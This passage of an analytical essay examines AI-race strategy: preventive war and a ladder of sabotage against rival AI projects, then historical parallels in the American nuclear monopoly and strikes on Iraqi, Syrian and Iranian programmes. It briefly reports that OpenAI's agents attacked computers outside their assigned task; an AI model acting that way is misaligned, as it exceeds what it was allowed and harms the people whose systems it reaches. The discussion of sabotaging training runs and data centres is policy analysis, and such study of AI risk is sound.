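Preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, have a long history, but Rendall and colleagues see several reasons why China and the United States might not launch one over AI. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the other side's programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless.

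These doubts change the numbers in the example. Let r be the weaker state's estimate of the chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, and suppose that the present split continues otherwise. Waiting is then worth 50 − 45r, and war is better only if r is above about 44%. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction would put r far below that. The losses from war matter just as much. If they were 45% instead of 20%, war would be worth 5%, no more than giving in to a rival that was certain to win, and in a nuclear war both countries would probably lose far more than they had at stake.

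Rendall and colleagues don't find this entirely reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. In the example, r would jump from almost nothing to almost one within months, leaving little time for diplomacy. They add that an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

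Some experts doubt that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects states to protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others argue that spies would soon erase any lead by stealing the technology. If these experts are right, the weaker state has no good reason to attack, but its leaders could still do so if they wrongly believed during a crisis that their rival was gaining a decisive advantage.

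The belief that the winner will take everything therefore does harm long before anyone has won. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", which in the example amounts to telling China that its 5% is coming. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing for superintelligence, judging by its public behaviour. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concluded that American-linked actors had almost entirely constructed the story of such a race. They add that Washington has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which it would be unlikely to do if it were consistently trying to win. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. Critch made the same prediction about companies that hear of a rival's plan to shut them down.

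### The threat of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think a bid for dominance would provoke an attack, but they see that threat as a source of stability. They argue that satellites would reveal a secret American project to build superintelligence, and that China would not wait until the United States could dictate terms to it. China would also have reason to act because it would suffer along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of their AI.

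Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD) in nuclear strategy. Each state expects its rivals to sabotage any project that threatens to give it a monopoly on power, so none dares to try. They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder that starts with espionage. The next rung is covert sabotage, where insiders or hackers spoil a training run so that the finished AI performs poorly. After that come overt cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

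Extending the earlier example shows why sabotage might be more likely than war. Suppose that sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the rival's project, which would preserve the present split, and that the saboteur gives up 3% to attempt it. If the attempt fails, the saboteur is back to waiting. The table gives the value of each option to the weaker state, as a percentage of everything in contention.

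| Chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage (r) | Wait | Go to war | Sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45.5 | 30 | 45.2 |
| 50% | 27.5 | 30 | 38 |
| 100% | 5 | 30 | 29 |

Sabotage is better than waiting once r exceeds about 11%, compared with 44% for war. A state could therefore have sound reasons to attack a rival's data centres while thinking the rival would probably never gain a decisive advantage.

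The victim might retaliate. If the saboteur expects retaliation to raise its loss from 3% to 15%, sabotage is never the best option in this example, whatever the value of r. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit retaliation by having states agree in advance on what each step of the ladder means, and by placing data centres far from cities. They also think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Training runs can go wrong without interference, so a victim might not know that it had been attacked. But a threat deters only if the target knows about it and can connect it with its own actions, so an unnoticed attack may delay one project without discouraging the next.

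Critics also question whether sabotage would be enough. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined programme, citing disagreement among analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and elsewhere. A state could also put its data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. The cost may not deter a government that thinks its survival depends on winning, since Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft already plan to spend hundreds of billions on data centres in a single year.

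MAIM also depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. They think visibility is probably high now, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of specialised chips, but that this could change. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could let AI systems inspect each other's data centres and report only whether anyone was breaking the rules. A state might accept this to avoid an attack. Mutually agreed inspections are much closer to an arms control treaty than to a standoff, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades.

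MAIM therefore shares a problem with the plans it is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if any rival thinks it poses an unacceptable risk. Each state makes that judgment alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies again, and the most alarmed government decides when an attack takes place. A few unnecessary attacks on data centres would be worth accepting to avoid extinction if they stayed small. But Barnett and Scher, who work for MIRI, rate the risk of war as high both under threatened sabotage and if the United States races for control, although they give no numbers and favour a third option, an agreed halt.

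### Playing out the race

No government has yet had to choose between waiting and attacking, so role-playing exercises are about the closest anyone has come to watching people decide. In Intelligence Rising, players act as leaders of governments and AI companies and take turns deciding what to develop and whom to cooperate with. Its organisers ran 43 games over four years and published lessons from them in 2024. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Computer security often mattered a great deal.

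This fits the commitment problem, in which rivals see that a deal would help them both but can't rely on each other to keep it. The evidence is weak, though, because the lessons come from what the organisers noticed while running the games. They can't be used to estimate r or the chance that a president would risk a real war, and players don't face the consequences of a real defeat.

### If the plan succeeded

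Rendall and colleagues accept that Aschenbrenner was right to fear a permanent dictatorship, but they argue that even if the United States won without a war, its monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. An obedient robot army would protect a dictator in Washington from coups and popular revolts just as it would protect one in Beijing. The plan might therefore destroy voters' power to remove their government, which is one of the main advantages a state has over a company.

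He also assumed that the winner would care about safety. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. A lead allows more time for safety work only if the people who hold it choose to use it that way. They may not, because each month of checking shrinks a lead that they have been arguing is a matter of national survival.

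Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom Rendall and colleagues cite on several of these points, call the race a "Manhattan trap" that defeats its own purpose. They argue that the race looks worth winning because people believe the first superintelligence will bring total power. The same belief gives rivals a reason to attack, gives the racers a reason to drop safety precautions, and gives whoever controls the winning AI a chance to take over at home. If the belief is false, the race is not worth these risks. A defender of racing could accept all of this and answer that the other side will race anyway, so it is still better to win. That answer depends heavily on what China is actually doing.

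Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against American security interests whatever one's ethical or political preferences. His claim holds only if the danger threatens the winner too, as loss of control does. Hendrycks and colleagues think losing control is likely if anyone lets AI systems improve themselves at full speed with today's safeguards. They compare the "double-digit" risk that officials might accept in a race with the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

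Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a country with a two-year lead would have time to avoid this. That is more plausible than the same claim about a country in a close race, but it depends on the lead being two years when it matters. In the same chapter, he argues that China could match the United States by building faster and stealing its methods, and that American laboratories were so insecure at the time that theft would be easy.

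### Amodei after two years

Amodei has moved some way from his 2024 position. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted that humanity's political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to gain. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's two reasons for pacing development. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress further, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computers outside their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents that misbehaved in the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

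Instead of a halt, he proposed that companies first let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

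The new proposal changes when and how rivals get a say. In the entente, an adversary would join after the coalition had isolated it and left it little choice. Under the new proposal, China could negotiate while it still had a competitive AI industry and could refuse, so its agreement would mean more. The coalition would also limit itself, which makes it easier to believe that its warnings about danger are sincere and not just a way to hold others back.

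Amodei still wanted to stop China from overtaking the United States. He supported restrictions on selling it chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of AI models, and measures to stop competitors from training their models on the outputs of American ones. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It applies a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one possible result, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. The article argues that Amodei expects this and hopes to prevent it with export controls. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips doesn't have that effect. The article notes that his essay has three paragraphs on chips and one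 sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

Stefan Bauschard, an education writer, asked on his blog how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it.

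Some of the reaction in China was hostile. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run newspaper Global Times wrote that the proposal would "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and exclude China from global AI governance. One newspaper doesn't decide Chinese policy, and Chinese officials might object to any American proposal, but the export controls made the accusation easy to believe. Trump also rejected the slowdown, even though the proposal was meant to protect the American lead.

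Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), turned to domestic law. He proposed principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. He argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. In 2024 he had put more weight on which countries would be ahead.

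## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States once had a lead in nuclear weapons similar to the one Aschenbrenner wants it to gain in AI. It alone had the atomic bomb from August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Many people thought nuclear war would become very likely once other countries had the bomb. The United States could try to stop them by force or seek an agreement under which no country would own the bomb.

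### What Bertrand Russell asked for

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and peace campaigner, is the best-known advocate of using force against the Soviet Union in this period. Hendrycks and colleagues write that he "proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise", but his own texts only partly support this.

Bertrand Russell began his first article on the atomic bomb three days after Hiroshima. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) wanted an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole right to make bombs, but he expected both great powers to refuse. As a "less Utopian and less desirable" possibility, he suggested that the United States could use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country that would not join it in a close military alliance. He thought this might require "one or two wars", which would be short. He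 feared that Washington's respect for international justice would prevent it from acting.

Russell was gloomier in September. He wrote to Gamel Brenan, a writer and friend, predicting a thirty-year war that would begin with the total destruction of London. He told her that only an American war on Russia within two years, to establish a world empire, could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. By October he was advocating something close to it in the magazine Cavalcade. He proposed a confederation with its own armed forces, which could justifiably go to war with the Soviet Union if it still refused to join after being given time to consider. He sent Clement Attlee, the prime minister, a paper on what America could do with the bomb.

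For the next two years he repeated this proposal in speeches and articles. In 1947 he said it was "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way if the rest of the world insisted on international control to the point of war. If it did not, the war would at least come while only one side had atomic bombs.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates three positions that people tend to confuse: calling for an immediate attack, calling for an ultimatum that one expects the other side to accept, and calling for an ultimatum that one expects it to refuse. Perkins finds that Russell never called for an immediate attack, and that from 1945 to 1947 he publicly called for an ultimatum that he expected to work. The exception is a private letter of May 1948 to Walter Marseille, an American who had sent him a paper proposing compulsory inspection. Russell wrote, "I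 do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe, which would then "be lost to civilization for centuries", but still thought the war would be worth it.

Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, goes further than Perkins and denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war at all. Blitz compares him to a police officer who tries to get a confession by warning a suspect that he could otherwise face the death penalty. Another Russell scholar, Douglas Lackey, thinks there is almost no difference between threatening war and advocating it when the ultimatum asks a state to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have given up only its right to arm itself and make war, and could have kept its socialism.

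The condition matters, since the Soviet government could have avoided the attack by admitting inspectors. But Russell meant the threat. He told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". It is fair to say that he proposed threatening nuclear war to force the Soviet Union to accept international control, and for a time in 1948 he privately expected the war and accepted it.

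In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, war before it had the bomb would be better than war afterwards. He was answering a question about Britain's chances of survival, and he recommended strengthening the Western alliance. Many people who heard him missed the condition. Nigel Lawson, then a pupil at the school and later chancellor of the exchequer, remembered the talk more than fifty years later as a plain call for a nuclear attack. In 1950, according to Bone, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted by 28 to 8 to condemn Russell's remarks on preventive war and called them incompatible with his presidency of the club. This fits Critch's warning about talk of pivotal acts, because frightened listeners may not remember the speaker's careful conditions.

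### Von Neumann and the generals

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory, attached no conditions. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces the line through two later books to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Clay Blair's 1957 obituary in Life magazine. The history site Bunk dates the remark to 1950 and warns that von Neumann enjoyed provoking people and may have said it for effect. If the date is right, the Soviet Union already had the bomb and the American monopoly was over.

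Some people inside the government held similar views. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the nuclear plants of any country it did not firmly trust. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic "nests" in a week if ordered to. The air force suspended him, and President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

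Perkins also mentions secret Pentagon plans from these years for surprise nuclear attacks, including BROILER and TROJAN. These plans do not establish that anyone recommended carrying them out, since military staffs plan for many wars that their governments do not intend to start.

### Why the United States did not attack

NSC-68, the policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, contains the fullest official statement against preventive war. It called the idea "generally unacceptable to Americans". It predicted that the public would support a war once it had begun, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many Americans, and even more Western Europeans, would doubt that the government had honestly tried every peaceful alternative. After such a war it would be hard "to create a satisfactory international order among nations", and victory would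 bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict with communism.

The drafters saw that the United States could win the war and still lack the cooperation it had fought for, which would be a legitimacy cost. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, concludes that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its monopoly.

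The military reasons were also strong. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and around fifty in mid-1948. Truman was shocked when David Lilienthal, the first head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told him in April 1947 how few there were. Specialists needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and in 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. The Red Army was within reach of the rest of Europe, and Russell, in his letter to Marseille, reported the view of professional strategists that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop it from reaching the Straits of Dover.

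In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of dropping 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities. They expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but no surrender. They thought the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda about the United States and make most of the population more willing to fight. NSC-68 likewise concluded that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin give in. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) conceded that the case for preventive war "would be hard to answer in purely military terms" if a first strike really could destroy the Soviet bomb programme, but doubted that it could.

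The moral and practical reasons against an attack were probably each sufficient, so nobody can be sure how much the moral ones contributed. Officials who thought an attack was wrong gave up nothing by opposing one that would also have failed, so their opposition is weak evidence that morality mattered. Better evidence is that even supporters of force expected it to matter. Russell identified morality as the obstacle in 1945, before anybody outside the government knew how few bombs there were.

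George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet power instead of attacking it, had another objection to Russell's approach. He thought the Soviet leaders were patient, because they believed history was on their side, and flexible as long as they could give way without humiliation. A public threat would make it harder for them to do that. Blitz regrets that Russell never seems to have answered this argument. The argument applies to any ultimatum from a state with a decisive advantage, because the threat may make it politically impossible for the other side to consent.

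### The plan for international control

Early in 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired a committee on how to control the bomb. Its expert advisers, led by Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought an agreement not to build bombs would fail if it were backed only by inspectors. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve largely the same steps, so inspectors would have to work out the intentions behind lawful activity. Few good scientists would want to spend their lives policing others.

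The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous activities, such as enriching uranium and making plutonium. Nations could still run safe activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation, so nobody would have to prove what the mine was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would still need time to make bombs, and its rivals would have plants nearby to do the same.

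Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He argued that a promise to punish a great power is worthless if that power can veto its own punishment. Acheson later wrote that the threat of punishment added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse. In his view, any violation serious enough to need punishment would probably lead to war whether or not the veto applied.

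The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its knowledge only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Each side was asking the other to take the risk first. The Soviet proposal required the United States to give up the bomb without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building one. The American one required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and factories, which were also targets, to a body in which American allies had a majority, while the United States still had the bomb.

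The veto was the Soviet Union's main protection in the UN, where it usually lost votes. Without it, a majority could have declared a violation and authorised a war. The authority would also have had power over Soviet energy and industry. It did not help that the United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested two in the Pacific that July. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto later blocked it in the Security Council.

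Stalin probably wanted the bomb whatever the terms, so a more generous offer would probably have failed too. He had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko's proposal contained no serious inspection. But Baruch's terms made refusal easy to defend, and they left other countries unable to tell whether Stalin had rejected control itself or only control on American terms.

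### What Zaidi and Dafoe learned from it

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI. They find that a frightening technology can create broad support for radical schemes of international control, including among people who would normally reject them. This supports the view that governments might agree to a halt. But they find that the support can be shallow or cynical. Some Americans backed the Baruch Plan because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and take the blame.

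They also think that secrecy mattered and may have done harm. Groves believed that the Soviet Union would need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, while some of the leading scientists said three or four, and secrecy made it hard to test such estimates in public. A government that expects its monopoly to last twenty years has little reason to compromise. Advocates of war made the same error. The strategists whom Russell consulted before May 1948 told him that the West would be stronger in a few years and that Russia would not yet have atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested one less than sixteen months after he wrote this.

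Zaidi and Dafoe describe policy in this period as closer to muddling through than to clear strategy. This is a problem for any plan that relies on a leader using a short period of superiority well. In 1945 the United States had an enormous lead, a victorious army and four years, but it neither reached an agreement that made the bomb safe nor seriously decided whether to use force. A company or president with an AI lead of a few months would have to do much better.

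### The world after the monopoly

An advocate of acting alone can point out that American restraint did not prevent an arms race and that waiting produced what Russell had feared. Britain, France and China followed the Soviet Union in building nuclear weapons, nine countries now have them, and the world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s.

Yet the war that the advocates of force thought nearly certain has not happened. If the chance of a nuclear war between the great powers had been 5% every year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 0.95^77, or about 2%. With a yearly risk of 1%, it would have been about 46%. Seventy-seven years without such a war are therefore strong evidence against the view that it was almost inevitable, but they do not show whether the world was fairly safe or survived roughly even odds. A preventive war would certainly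 have killed millions of people to avoid a danger that its supporters had probably overestimated.

Agreement with the same states also became possible later. The United States and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, jointly drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty and eventually destroyed most of their warheads. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China tested a bomb in 1964 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. These agreements were much weaker than the international ownership that Acheson's advisers had wanted. A defender of acting alone would say, correctly, that consent came after the danger had spread, and would add that this would be too late for AI.

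### Where the parallel with AI breaks down

That objection depends on the most important difference between the two technologies. A bomb does not launch itself, so countries that both have bombs can deter each other and survive long enough to negotiate. If Yudkowsky is right, an unaligned AGI would kill everyone no matter who built it, so rivals could not spend twenty years learning to live with each other's AGIs. For someone who thinks AI will remain a weapon under human control, the nuclear record is much more encouraging.

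The leader's position is also different. In 1945 only the US government had the bomb. Today private companies build the most advanced AI, and both leading countries could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that governments may disagree about who is ahead. The Acheson-Lilienthal scheme relied on every bomb program needing uranium. AI chips could play a similar part, but better algorithms can make existing chips more productive, which has no parallel in uranium mining.

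An aligned superintelligence might be able to disable every rival project in an afternoon without killing anybody. Its owner would then not face the military obstacles that held the United States back, which were the Red Army, the small stockpile and Harmon's estimate of 2.7 million deaths. The owner would still face the objections in NSC-68 that the cause would be doubtful, allies would be alienated and nobody else would have accepted the resulting order. The United States never had the option of an attack that would have worked, so the 1940s are not evidence that those objections alone would prevent one.

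## Air strikes on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran

The United States decided against attacking the Soviet nuclear programme, but governments have since bombed programmes that frightened them. The Israeli attack on Iraq in 1981 and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are the closest real examples of a state destroying another's dangerous technology without its consent. Both countries were under international inspection before they were attacked, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and admit its inspectors. Comparing how much the inspectors could see before and after an attack gives a rough measure of how much the attack reduced cooperation.

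### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and French technicians worked at the site.

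The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously passed Resolution 487 twelve days later. The resolution "strongly condemns" the attack, calls it a serious threat to the IAEA's whole inspection system, and says that Iraq is entitled to redress, but imposes no sanctions. The United States delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft to Israel for a few months. The IAEA's member states cut off technical aid to Israel and in 1982 rejected its delegates' credentials, and the Americans walked out in protest. The diplomatic penalties for Israel were real but small, which would reasonably encourage somebody considering a similar attack.

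Using Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no real weapons programme, and that Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor prompted Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. He released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had detained, and Jafar went to work on enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and Iraq could attempt it without a large, well-known foreign reactor.

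Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. The exact figures are somewhat suspect, because Hamza was campaigning against Saddam at the time and wrongly warned that Iraq was again close to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's account does not depend on them. Iraq admitted IAEA inspectors to its declared facilities throughout the 1980s, but they did not discover the secret work.

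### Whether the strike bought time

Defenders of the attack point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force's former commander for making that war much easier. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was a slower and more difficult route than plutonium, and that the secret programme was badly run. But she concludes that Iraq was close to having a weapon by 1991.

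The two sides disagree mostly about what Osirak would have produced. To make bombs with it, Iraq would have had to deceive or expel both the French and the inspectors, which would at least have given other countries a warning. Hamza himself said that the reactor would have yielded much less plutonium than Israel feared. But Saddam was willing to break the treaty in secret after 1981, so it is hard to be confident that he would have respected it if Israel had not attacked.

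An example with invented numbers shows how both sides can have a point. Suppose a government has a 30% chance of deciding to build a bomb if nobody attacks it, and would need five years to build one. An attack raises the chance to 80%, but the government's new route to a bomb takes twelve years. Over the next ten years, the attack cuts the risk of a bomb from 30% to zero. Over fifteen years, it raises the risk from 30% to 80%. Whether the attack was wise depends on what happens during the delay.

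Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, which Israel had not planned. After the invasion, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its reactors. The French fuel had been in Iraq since before the 1981 attack. American planners had only two nuclear targets on their list when the air campaign began in January 1991, but inspectors later found more than twenty sites. The inspectors were allowed in because the Security Council had made inspection a condition of the ceasefire. They removed the fuel and destroyed the enrichment equipment, which neither the 1981 attack nor the 1991 air campaign had managed to do.

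Iraq accepted the inspectors unwillingly and obstructed them for years. But they had a mandate from the UN Security Council, which included some countries friendly to Iraq, and a coalition army had just defeated Iraq. An actor working alone might have the military strength but not the mandate, and would have to supply its own inspectors.

### Syria and the wider record

The Israeli attack on Syria in September 2007 went much more smoothly. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American intelligence later described as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which made it hard to demand redress for the loss of one. North Korea was one of the few governments to condemn the attack. Kennan had objected that a public ultimatum humiliates its target. Israel's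 silence avoided this by letting the Syrian president choose not to respond without appearing to back down.

Syria bulldozed the site within weeks. It allowed the IAEA one visit in June 2008, when inspectors found particles of processed uranium, and then refused further access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Syria agreed to open the suspect sites again only in 2025, after rebels had overthrown the government. The attack therefore ended the project with little diplomatic backlash, but outsiders took four years to establish what Israel had bombed and much longer to regain access. A worldwide attack on AI chips would be impossible to keep quiet in this way.

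Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, two American political scientists, compared attacks on nuclear facilities in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). The earliest were the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, and later ones included Iraq's attacks on an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr in the 1980s. Kreps and Fuhrmann distinguish between direct delay, caused by destroying equipment, and indirect delay, caused when foreign suppliers become unwilling to help the target rebuild. France, for instance, never replaced Osirak. They find that attacks have sometimes delayed a programme, but they are cautious about expecting the same from future ones.

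There have been few such attacks, and many happened during larger wars, so it's hard to separate the effect of bombing a laboratory from the effect of losing the war. The indirect delay also matters less for a country that can build everything itself, as Iran largely could by 2025 and the leading AI countries largely can.

In an earlier statistical study covering 1941 to 2000, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined when states attack nuclear programmes or seriously consider it. They found that a history of violent conflict, a highly autocratic target and opposed foreign policies all made this more likely. They found little evidence that fear of retaliation held attackers back. This suggests that warnings about the consequences may not restrain a government that is frightened enough.

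### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran's programme was much larger than Iraq's or Syria's, with 22 declared facilities. Its cooperation with inspectors was already poor. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and shut them out of the workshops where it made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-state board found Iran in breach of its obligations over undeclared nuclear material.

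That same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the agency cancelled the visit. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, complains that fifteen months later the agency still did not know the plant's precise location.

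Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three facilities on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), the attacks affected a reactor under construction and seven facilities that held nuclear material. Iran says they also hit the new plant at Isfahan. The other thirteen facilities were unaffected. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June because they were in danger, so the bombing caused the first loss of access. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

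Some inspections then resumed. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in late August, and on 9 September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting every declared facility. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once by the end of February 2026, except a power station in the early stages of construction. Iran had not let them into any site that had been attacked.

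Iran's ambassador blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks (Najafi, 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*). In February 2026 Iran wrote to the agency that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while threats continued, and that removing the threats would make more cooperation possible. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, answered that a treaty obligation could not depend on the threats being removed.

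Grossi had the better legal case, but Iran's concern is easy to understand, since an attacker could use a report on what survived the bombing to choose its next targets. Iran would have given the same explanation if it had only wanted to hide its uranium, so nobody outside the country can tell which motive led to its refusal.

Factors besides the bombing also damaged cooperation. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes the foreign minister's complaint that the resolution had disrupted cooperation, but also reports that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

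### The second round of attacks

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on inspections. The agency expected technical talks in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that the first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images later showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, to a heavy water plant, and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

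The agency stopped its inspections for a second time. When some resumed in June, they covered only Bushehr. Iran had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities after the first attacks, so the second round ended access that the agency still had.

A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June raised hopes of further progress. Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Tehran would allow this only after a final deal. The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. The United States then resumed its attacks, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026).

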